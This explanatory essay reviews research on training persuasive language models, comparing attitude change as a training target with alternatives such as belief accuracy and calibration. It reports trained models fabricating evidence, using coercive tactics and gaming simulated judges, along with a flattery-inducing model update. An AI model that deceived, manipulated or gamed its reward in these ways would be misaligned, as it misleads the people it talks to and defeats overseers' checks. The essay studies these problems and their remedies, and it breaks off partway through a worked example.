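# What to train a persuasive AI on instead of attitude change

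## How an AI is trained to persuade, and the objection to it

A persuasive AI is a system that changes what people believe or do by talking with them. Nearly all such systems today are large language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of writing to produce text. They can already negotiate prices, encourage charitable giving and get people to take part in wellness programmes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, on British policy questions the debaters had picked. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

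A general-purpose model can persuade without special training. A developer who wants a stronger persuader can train the model further, but must then choose a training target, the quantity that training rewards the system for raising. The usual choice is attitude change, which is the shift in a person's stated agreement with a position from before a message to after it. Attitude change is easy to collect and compute. Most of the problems with it arise because it doesn't measure whether the position is true or how the message persuaded the person.

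### An invented example

In this invented case, a city council proposes a daily charge for driving into the centre and puts an assistant on its website to discuss the plan with residents. One resident, a care worker who drives to work before the buses start running, rates her agreement with the charge at 35 out of 100.

She asks whether traffic fell in other cities that brought in a charge, which is a question of fact with an answer on record. She asks whether it will fall here, and since nobody knows yet, an honest answer is a forecast with a probability attached. She also asks how a charge could reduce traffic when people still have to get to work. To answer that, the assistant has to explain a mechanism: who switches to the bus, who travels at a different hour, and who drives around the edge of the zone and adds to congestion on other streets. Then she asks whether it is fair to charge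 her the same as a well-paid lawyer, which is a question of value that traffic counts can't settle.

Suppose she ends the conversation at 60. The attitude change is 25 points whether the assistant described the other cities' records accurately, made up a city where traffic halved, or told her that her neighbours had all come round and would think her selfish.

### Training by reward

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the developer gives the model a prompt and rates its responses using one or more reward signals. The developer then updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. No one has to show the model a good answer. Whatever raised the score becomes more common, including things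 the score's designers didn't have in mind.

In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the score. When the aim is persuasion, the score comes from a listener.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a courtroom game out of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The model in training plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed set of evidence. Another language model plays a juror. They have three exchanges, and after each one the juror model reports its probability of convicting, from 0 to 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

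reward = final belief − initial belief.

If a juror starts at 0.1 and finishes at 0.7, the prosecutor's reward is 0.6. The training method compares several attempts at the same case. If three attempts leave that juror at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the update pushes the model toward the arguments of the 0.7 attempt and away from those of the 0.2 attempt. *ToMAP* (2025) uses a variant that rewards each message based on how much the listener's agreement with the target claim rises, with a given rise counting for more when agreement is already high.

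The juror in this game is a simulated listener, a language model that stands in for a person during training and reports beliefs or answers tests. Developers use simulated listeners because training requires a very large number of scored conversations, and people are slow and expensive. But developers can also start from human data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations with real participants to train a model to predict, from the text so far, how far the person's belief would move. In later conversations, the persuader drafted 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the predictor picked the one with the highest forecast. This step doesn't retrain the persuader, but it still selects the replies people read by their predicted effect on attitudes.

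### Measuring attitude change in people

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant a conversation partner. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated the same stance again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral, nonpolitical subject.

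The control group matters because ratings can change without any persuasion. People reconsider, misread the scale, or answer a repeated question a little differently. Suppose residents of the invented city who discuss the charge go from an average of 40 to 52, while residents who chat about gardening go from 40 to 43. The effect of the persuasive conversation is then 9 points, not 12. Because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, researchers can subtract the control group's final average from the other group's and use the earlier ratings to make the estimate more precise.

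The meaning of an effect size also depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) likewise used a scale from 0 to 100, but its control participants read information cards that leaned toward one side. An effect in that design is what conversation adds to one-sided reading. It would probably be smaller than an effect measured against a chat about gardening, even for the same persuader, so figures from the two designs should not be ranked together.

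A reward computed at the end of a conversation also gives equal weight to attitude change that lasts and attitude change that fades. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

An experiment measures an average over a group, so it cannot show whether the care worker in particular would have drifted upwards anyway. Training, however, requires a score for each conversation. Comparing several attempts to persuade the same simulated juror partly replaces a control group, because any drift common to all the attempts cancels out. But the comparison does not show that the juror's 0.7 resembles a belief that a person would hold.

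### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives definitions that show how the care worker's three possible conversations differ. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could in theory resist. This covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is also likely to convince people, but it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.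 Deception is a type of manipulation.

Neither definition requires an intention, so a language model can be judged without asking what it intends. The line is still hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his or her body. They also count sound arguments as disguised manipulation when the language is too technical for the audience to follow.

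The same work distinguishes outcome harm, which comes from the result of persuasion, from process harm, which comes from manipulative elements in the process. If an AI system uses good evidence to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and that person goes on to develop an eating disorder, that is outcome harm without process harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, whatever the result. If the assistant shames the care worker into supporting the charge, it has harmed her in this sense even if the charge benefits her.

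In studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and recorded changes in what participants believed and did as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how successful the influence was. A developer therefore cannot infer one harm from the other, and a training target based only on outcomes may miss a good deal of manipulation.

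The process-based objection holds that influence can be wrong because of how someone produced it or how it works, even if the resulting belief is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, since most people find it implausible that manipulating someone for their own good is never wrong. It quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who says a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Training for effect looks like a systematic search for such levers, because it keeps arguments that moved listeners, whether they are sound or rigged. Truth is not an obvious defence either, because the philosopher Moti Gorin argues that one person can manipulate another while offering only good reasons. On this view, the council's assistant could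 tell the care worker only relevant truths and still wrong her, because training had selected those truths for their power to move her.

### Goodhart's law

Attitude change has another weakness, whatever one's view on the ethics of influence. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

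The law applies to persuasion roughly as follows. In ordinary conversation, a large shift in someone's opinion may be a fair sign that they heard a good argument. Training then searches for anything that produces large shifts, which includes not only good arguments but also flattery, pressure and invented evidence. As the search turns up more of these other methods, a large shift becomes weaker evidence of a good argument.

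Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the model gets better at raising its score on both old and new examples, but higher scores stop reflecting what its designers wanted. Typically the score keeps rising while quality peaks and then declines, so testing the model on new conversations will not expose the problem if the tester scores them with the same measure.

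OpenAI ran into something like this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in most of the company's tests and with the small group of users who tried it first, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release. The case is only suggestive, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check, but it doesn't present this as an experimental result.

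Gaming a target means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. A model can do this without planning to, because training reinforces any method it happens to produce that raises the score. A persuader can game attitude change in two ways. It can raise the number that a simulated listener reports without doing anything that would persuade a person. Or it can persuade people by methods that make the change in attitude worthless to them, such as the invented evidence that Wei and colleagues saw increase under their reward. A campaign that cares only about winning might worry about just the first problem, but a council that wants residents to reach a considered view has to worry about both.

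### Five other things to reward

Researchers and designers have several alternatives to attitude change. In the case of the congestion charge, the assistant could earn its reward for any of these:

1. Belief accuracy, meaning how close residents' beliefs come to the truth on questions that have a known answer, such as what happened to traffic in cities that already charge.
2. Calibration, the match between the probabilities that residents state and how often things turn out true, so that claims they hold at 70% come true 70% of the time.
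3. Understanding, which a designer can score as learning gain, the improvement in a resident's test performance from before the conversation to after it, preferably with a transfer test: problems that the conversation did not cover, which the resident tackles without help.
4. Resistance to counterargument, or how much of a resident's change of belief remains after he or she hears the case against it.
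5. Informed after-the-fact approval, a resident's judgment, after learning how and why the assistant influenced him or her, that the influence was acceptable.

Belief accuracy and calibration both eventually need a fact to check against, and the care worker's question about fairness has none. The other three depend less on a known answer and more on the choice of test, the choice of opposing case, or what the resident learns about the influence. For each of the five, a designer needs to know whether anyone can measure it, how a system could game it, and whether it answers the process-based objection.

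## What training on attitude change produces, and attempts to repair it

Any of these five targets has to do better than attitude change, so a designer needs to know what attitude change produces. The largest body of evidence is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The study covered 707 political issues, and a language model with web search checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims made by the persuading models. On a sample of messages, the checker's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

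The researchers tried to make models more persuasive by training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, and by using the reply-picking method described above, whose predictor of attitude change they call a reward model. On two of Meta's open Llama models, imitation added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect, which could easily be chance, while the reward model added 2.32 points. The reward model raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger and costlier version of GPT-4o. On commercial models it added an average of only 0.63 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for picking among them to make much difference.

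Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the reward model picked the replies, the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate dropped by 2.2 points. Imitation, which had not made the models more persuasive, raised that share by 4.9 points. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so this is weak evidence about training for persuasion specifically. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

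Training on attitude change does not always produce a stronger persuader. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small Llama model on persuasive arguments. They then gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer whichever had changed readers' attitudes more. In an experiment with 835 people, training on the arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, while the preference stage added a negligible 0.03. In the British experiments, imitation failed and selection by predicted effect worked. The methods differ in too many ways to explain why the results differ. For example, Dalmiere and colleagues' participants read fixed texts instead of having conversations, and the preference stage changed the model itself instead of choosing among its replies.

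### Quantity of information

Models seem to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers randomly assigned models one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or describing what other people think. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the approaches, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change.

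When models made more claims, those claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of quantity by making one version of the AI write at the length and pace of elite debaters. The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The slowed version made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Debaters who had spent about eight hours being coached with the AI lost to the full-speed version by 4.1 points but tied with the slowed one. Listeners' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it each fell by about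 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by roughly half as much.

That is good but inconclusive evidence that making more claims is more persuasive. The slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting, and either could have made it less persuasive. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims but didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Still, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

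Nobody yet knows why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing. Listeners may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. If so, a long list persuades partly through a mental shortcut, even when every claim is true.

False claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. In the 2025 study, the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. A persuader trained on attitude change may therefore gain nothing from a given falsehood, but it also loses nothing. A model that adds a twentieth fact about congestion charging is probably more likely to get it wrong than one that stops at the five best-known facts,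 and the training target gives it no reason to stop.

### Is persuasion by information the good kind?

Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* treats the 2025 results as good news. Facts and arguments accounted for most of the persuasion, while personal tailoring and the psychological techniques added little, so he thinks language models persuade much as people always have. He also expects dishonesty to make models less persuasive, because people will stop trusting models that mislead them. Books full of lies have existed for thousands of years, he argues, without giving writers the power to make anyone believe anything.

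This argument has some merit, since the care worker can check traffic counts from other cities but not a remark about what her neighbours think of her. But it depends on listeners noticing when the facts are wrong, and in the 2026 study they mostly didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Distrust might still build up over years as journalists and rivals expose the errors, but that would be too late to affect a reward the system receives at the end of each conversation.

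Stafford acknowledges part of the problem in a side note on accuracy, where he says that a system whose errors neither help nor hinder its persuasion sounds a lot like "the formal definition of bullshit".

### The Old Bailey experiments

The British experiments selected replies by their predicted effect. Wei and colleagues went further and trained models directly on each listener's change of belief in the courtroom game described above. Researchers can also count fabrications in this game, because each trial has a fixed list of evidence. Evidence the prosecutor cites is fabricated if it isn't on the list and doesn't follow from it.

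The experiment used 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913, with 100 kept back for testing. The prosecutors were small models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the juror was a larger model. A neutral juror began with a 0.5 probability of convicting and a stubborn one with 0.1.

After 100 rounds of training, the researchers had a separate instance of the juror's model read the transcripts and mark which of 42 persuasion tactics the prosecutor had used. They classed 11 of the 42 tactics as misaligned, including ones that distort the facts, such as false information and misrepresentation, and coercive ones, such as threats, impersonating an authority or pressing the juror to change its belief.

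Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so the trained prosecutors brought jurors to near certainty in almost every case, whether the evidence was strong or weak.

Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. One example comes from the trial of Francis Smith, indicted in 1804 for murdering Thomas Millwood during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith. The record includes the rumours and a relative's warning to Millwood about his white clothing. A prosecutor added that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the death, which isn't in the record.

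Prosecutors trained against the neutral juror used false information in 73% of games, and those trained against the stubborn juror used it in nearly all of them. Making a simulated listener more resistant is therefore no safeguard unless it also gets better at spotting false information. The trained prosecutors also said things like "I urge you to update your belief", which seem aimed at the number the juror reports and have nothing to do with the case. These habits carried over to two games that the models had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition advice.

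To find out why, the researchers compared 8,800 transcripts, adjusting for how easy each case was and for the prompt and model used. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with belief change. Logical argument also had a positive association, so a model could score highly by arguing honestly, but the reward did not favour this over the other tactics.

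In the British experiments, by contrast, false claims had not made the model more persuasive. One possible reason is that a model discussing immigration or housing has plenty of real facts to use, whereas a prosecutor with a short evidence list soon runs out and can only add claims by inventing them. The listeners also differed, since the British experiments used people and the prosecutor addressed a language model.

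Some of the fabrications were unintentional. Wei and colleagues later showed the prosecutor models their own invented claims and asked whether the claims were true. Models from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones did, and they made more mistakes when answering as the prosecutor. Training on belief change had apparently made them worse at recognizing their own fabrications.

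### Penalties for forbidden tactics

Wei and colleagues first tried to fix this without changing the reward. They gave the prosecutors definitions of the acceptable and unacceptable tactics. Before training, this cut misaligned tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the tactics quickly came back as training went on. Sometimes a model correctly listed in its written reasoning what it must not do, then did it anyway in its speech to the juror. The researchers also trained the models to recognize fabrications. The models became nearly perfect at this but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

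The researchers then added a penalty to the reward. Leaving out the formatting bonus, it became:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics used.

Suppose one prosecutor moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 but uses two forbidden tactics, so it earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Another moves the juror only from 0.1 to 0.5 but uses no forbidden tactics, so it earns 0.4. Training now favours the honest speech, although it persuaded less.

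After 200 rounds with the penalty, misaligned tactics per game had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Coercion fell more than distortion. This may be partly because the penalty formula counts each tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence receives no further penalty for inventing another five.

The penalty also made the models less persuasive. Belief shift grew by only 27% and 26% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. The best results came from models that had first learned from clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Their misaligned tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and their belief shift grew by 31% and 49%. Some of the lost persuasiveness is hardly a loss, since it came from fabricated evidence. A developer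 who sells persuasion may disagree, and can always turn the penalty down.

The penalty applies only to listed tactics that the auditing model recognizes. Training will still favour any other form of pressure that moves the juror. The formula also has no term for whether the juror ends up right, so a prosecutor who uses permitted tactics to convict an innocent person receives the same reward as one who secures a sound conviction.

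### Instructions to be accurate

A simpler repair is to tell the persuader to say only true things. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. A web-connected language model fact-checked the theories and classed 91% of them as false.

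The first two experiments allowed the model to lie. In the third, its instructions were to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both truth and persuasion.

| Model (participants) | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for / against | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
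| GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% | 97% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate (818) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% | 85% |

A one-sentence instruction removed most of the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories but barely reduced its ability to argue against them. The three experiments recruited separate samples, but differences between the samples are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

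Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory but started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

Persuasion by misleading truths, or paltering, remained. A model can emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context, and place true statements side by side so that they imply something false. In all three experiments, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The council's assistant could do the same to the care worker by accurately describing three cities where traffic fell and not mentioning two where it came back.

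In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy as more informative, with stronger arguments, than the AI that argued against it. In the first, their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the AI that argued for the conspiracy. These results count against Stafford's expectation that unreliable persuaders will lose their audience, at least until someone corrects the false claims. When a second conversation rebutted those claims, belief in the conspiracy fell below where it had started.

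A fourth experiment used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. When arguing for the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. False claims made up 41% of Claude's claims, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to mislead. Developers can evidently build such restraint into a model, though most developers in this experiment had not.

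The experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theory had a large effect on what people were willing to post, while arguing for it had little effect, even though both changed private belief by similar amounts. A score based on attitude change would be about the same for both.

The instruction has a serious weakness as a repair for training, because training can override it. Costello and colleagues gave it to models that had already been trained, so no reward worked against it. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors also had instructions, and training overrode them. The instruction also applies to each statement separately, whereas the listener forms a belief from the whole conversation. It doesn't reward the system for leaving that belief closer to the truth.

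### Competition between persuaders

A designer can also give the persuader an opponent instead of restricting it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Each debater tries only to win. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage.

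*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, though software showed the judges which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a conversation with a single adviser, who argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct.

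The researchers then made the AI systems more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keeping the one that a stand-in for the judge preferred. Hackenburg and colleagues used much the same selection method. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a similar advantage for debate when training changes the models themselves. Its debaters used more evidence from the text as they improved.

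An opponent can also make a judge harder to fool during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the solver's reward was *r*, the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution and earned 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only for monitoring, not to calculate either reward.

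Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined, because the solver was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and held up as training continued.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, a tactic similar to the flood of claims that works on people. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless designers add such restrictions.

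Evidence from people without a hidden text or an answer key is more limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who read a debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those who heard from a single adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return toward chance.

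AI judges were less dependable, which is a problem for any training method that relies on simulated listeners. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

Making models compete does not by itself prevent harmful content. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, and trained them on whichever version the audience preferred. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts contained less disinformation after training but encouraged unsafe behaviour more often. Misleading sales pitches and election disinformation became more common in both models.

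These rivals never answered each other, and the audience was choosing what it liked; there was no correct answer to find. Debate seems to work better when the opponent gains by exposing an error and the judge is trying to get the answer right. A debate over the care worker's question about fairness would meet only the first condition.

Debate changes the setting, but the training target is still attitude change. A debater assigned the false answer earns its full reward if it wins. If the judge usually reaches the truth, the competition between debaters produces that result; neither is rewarded for informing the judge.

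Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared this target directly with one based on truth. They kept the debate rules the same and changed only the measure of success. They evolved written debating strategies over 20 generations without retraining the models. In each generation, they discarded the worse half of the strategies and had a model write variations on the rest.

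In the persuasion version, each strategy had a rating, *R*, like a chess player's. The expected chance that strategy *i* would beat strategy *j* was

1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400)),

so a lead of 400 points meant winning about 91% of the time. In the truth version, two strategies formed a team, and the difficulty of the question took the place of the opponent's rating. The team's rating went up when the judge chose the correct answer.

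Strategies evolved for truth often scored higher on the questions used during evolution, but they lost much of that advantage on new questions. There, strategies evolved for persuasion did surprisingly well, frequently matching or beating them. This is weaker evidence against truth as a target than it seems, because some runs used as few as three questions, which are easy to fit by accident. With 100 questions and a mid-sized model, the truth version had a slight edge. In one persuasion run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations, and Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone.

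Their truth version rewards the system when the judge ends up with a correct belief. A reward for reducing belief misalignment, the gap between what a listener believes and what is true, also favors correct beliefs. Both need many questions with known answers, because a system trained on only a handful can raise its score on those without getting better at informing people about the rest.

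## Rewarding movement toward true beliefs

A developer who wants to reward belief accuracy needs a list of claims that somebody has already shown to be true or false. Before the conversation, the listener says how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 1, and afterwards answers the same questions again. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The error on a claim is the distance between the listener's number and the right one, and the system earns the reduction in error:

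reward = |truth − belief before| − |truth − belief after|,

summed over all the claims on the list.

Suppose the care worker has heard that a charge halved traffic in a neighbouring city. The claim is false, and she gives it a probability of 0.30. If the council's assistant persuades her to raise that to 0.60, it receives a reward of +0.30 when the target is attitude change. Under the new target it receives −0.30, because her error has grown from 0.30 to 0.60.

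For a true claim, raising someone's belief from 0.30 to 0.60 earns +0.30 whether the reward is for belief accuracy or attitude change. Rewarding belief accuracy therefore amounts to rewarding attitude change in a direction set by an answer key. That is still a large improvement. An AI prosecutor trained this way would lose reward for persuading a juror that an innocent person is guilty. But it could still invent evidence against guilty people without losing reward, unless the juror's belief in that evidence was also scored.

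### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model on a reward of this kind, though their subject was deception rather than persuasion. Existing measures of deception mostly look at what the speaker said, and so they can miss a listener who comes away misled without having heard a single falsehood. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the listener's beliefs instead. Their formula is

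belief misalignment = (‖φ − b_n‖₁ − ‖φ − b_0‖₁) / n,

where φ is the list of correct values, b_0 is what the listener believed before the speaker's first message, and b_n is what the listener believed after the speaker's nth and last. The double bars mean adding up the differences, fact by fact. A positive score means that the speaker left the listener further from the truth, so training rewards low scores.

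In one example, a house is big, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer starts by believing it has all five features, so two of those beliefs are wrong. The seller describes the house honestly and the buyer ends with no errors, so the score, averaged over three turns, is −0.67. A rival measure called deceptive regret adds up how far the listener's beliefs move in any direction. The same honest seller scores 2 on this measure, which usually runs from 0 to 2.5, because it counts corrections the same way as deceptions.

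Dividing the total change by the number of messages is reasonable for comparing conversations but risky in a reward. A seller who corrects two errors in one message scores −2, while a seller who takes four messages to correct them scores −0.5. A misleading seller could also shrink its penalty by sending more messages. A designer would do better to use the total change.

The experiments used four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus, and two negotiators divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Language models played both parties in all four tasks, and nobody told the listener to expect deception. A language model also supplied the listener's beliefs after each message.

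Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with their ratings (0.788), followed by deceptive regret (0.738), but with only 60 dialogues, the gap between the two could easily be chance. Three measures that had a model judge the speaker's messages one by one had lower correlations, between 0.584 and 0.672. The raters were judging the speaker, and no one checked whether a person in the listener's place would have ended up with the beliefs that the model reported.

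In another example, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and never admits that the charity has yet to help 100 children. A count of deceptive messages gives 0, but belief misalignment is 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to the omission. There is some reason to doubt this, because even before the worker spoke, the donor wrongly believed that the charity had helped 100 children, and the score doesn't count mistaken beliefs that stay the same. The score came from two new mistaken beliefs, that the charity had high administrative costs and that the kitchen was not its next project. The simulated donor seems to have lost track of the conversation, which was almost entirely about the kitchen.

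### What the training achieved

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the house task. They trained a small Llama model on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and kept 2,400 for testing. They first trained the model to imitate dialogues, then used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train it further with a reward for lowering belief misalignment. The task score in the last column measures how well the seller did its job.

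| Model | Belief misalignment | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama as released for chat | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama before any chat training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained for task score only | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Trained to lower belief misalignment (PPO) | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception relative to the released chat model, from 0.49 to 0.11. The reduction is 56% relative to imitating the filtered dialogues, which barely lowered the task score.

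Either percentage depends on which score is set as zero. Raw scores on this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling was linear, a seller who left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score about 0.67. In that case, the released model, which scored 0.49, already left buyers better informed on average, and the trained model moved them toward the truth about three times as fast. This is a good result, but calling it a 77.6% cut in deception misdescribes what changed.

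Task score fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice. Honesty can't fully explain the drop, because the model trained only for task score also finished at 0.40. An honest seller with a small house on a noisy street would be expected to lose a few viewings, but something about the training itself probably also made the models worse at selling.

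Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors on belief change, and the larger one more than doubled its fabrications on the same house and nutrition tasks. The models and the scoring differ, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two rewards, but the results point in opposite directions, as one would hope.

Telling a model to be honest was much less dependable on the house task than in the conspiracy experiments. The instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's belief misalignment from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised a Mistral model's from 0.30 to 0.56.

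### Blanket doubt

A system can reduce a listener's total error without teaching the listener anything. Suppose the council tests residents on ten claims about the congestion charge, and one resident assigns each claim a probability of 0.6. Eight of the claims are false and two are true, which is a likely mix because people who write such tests tend to collect misconceptions. Her total error is 8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.6.

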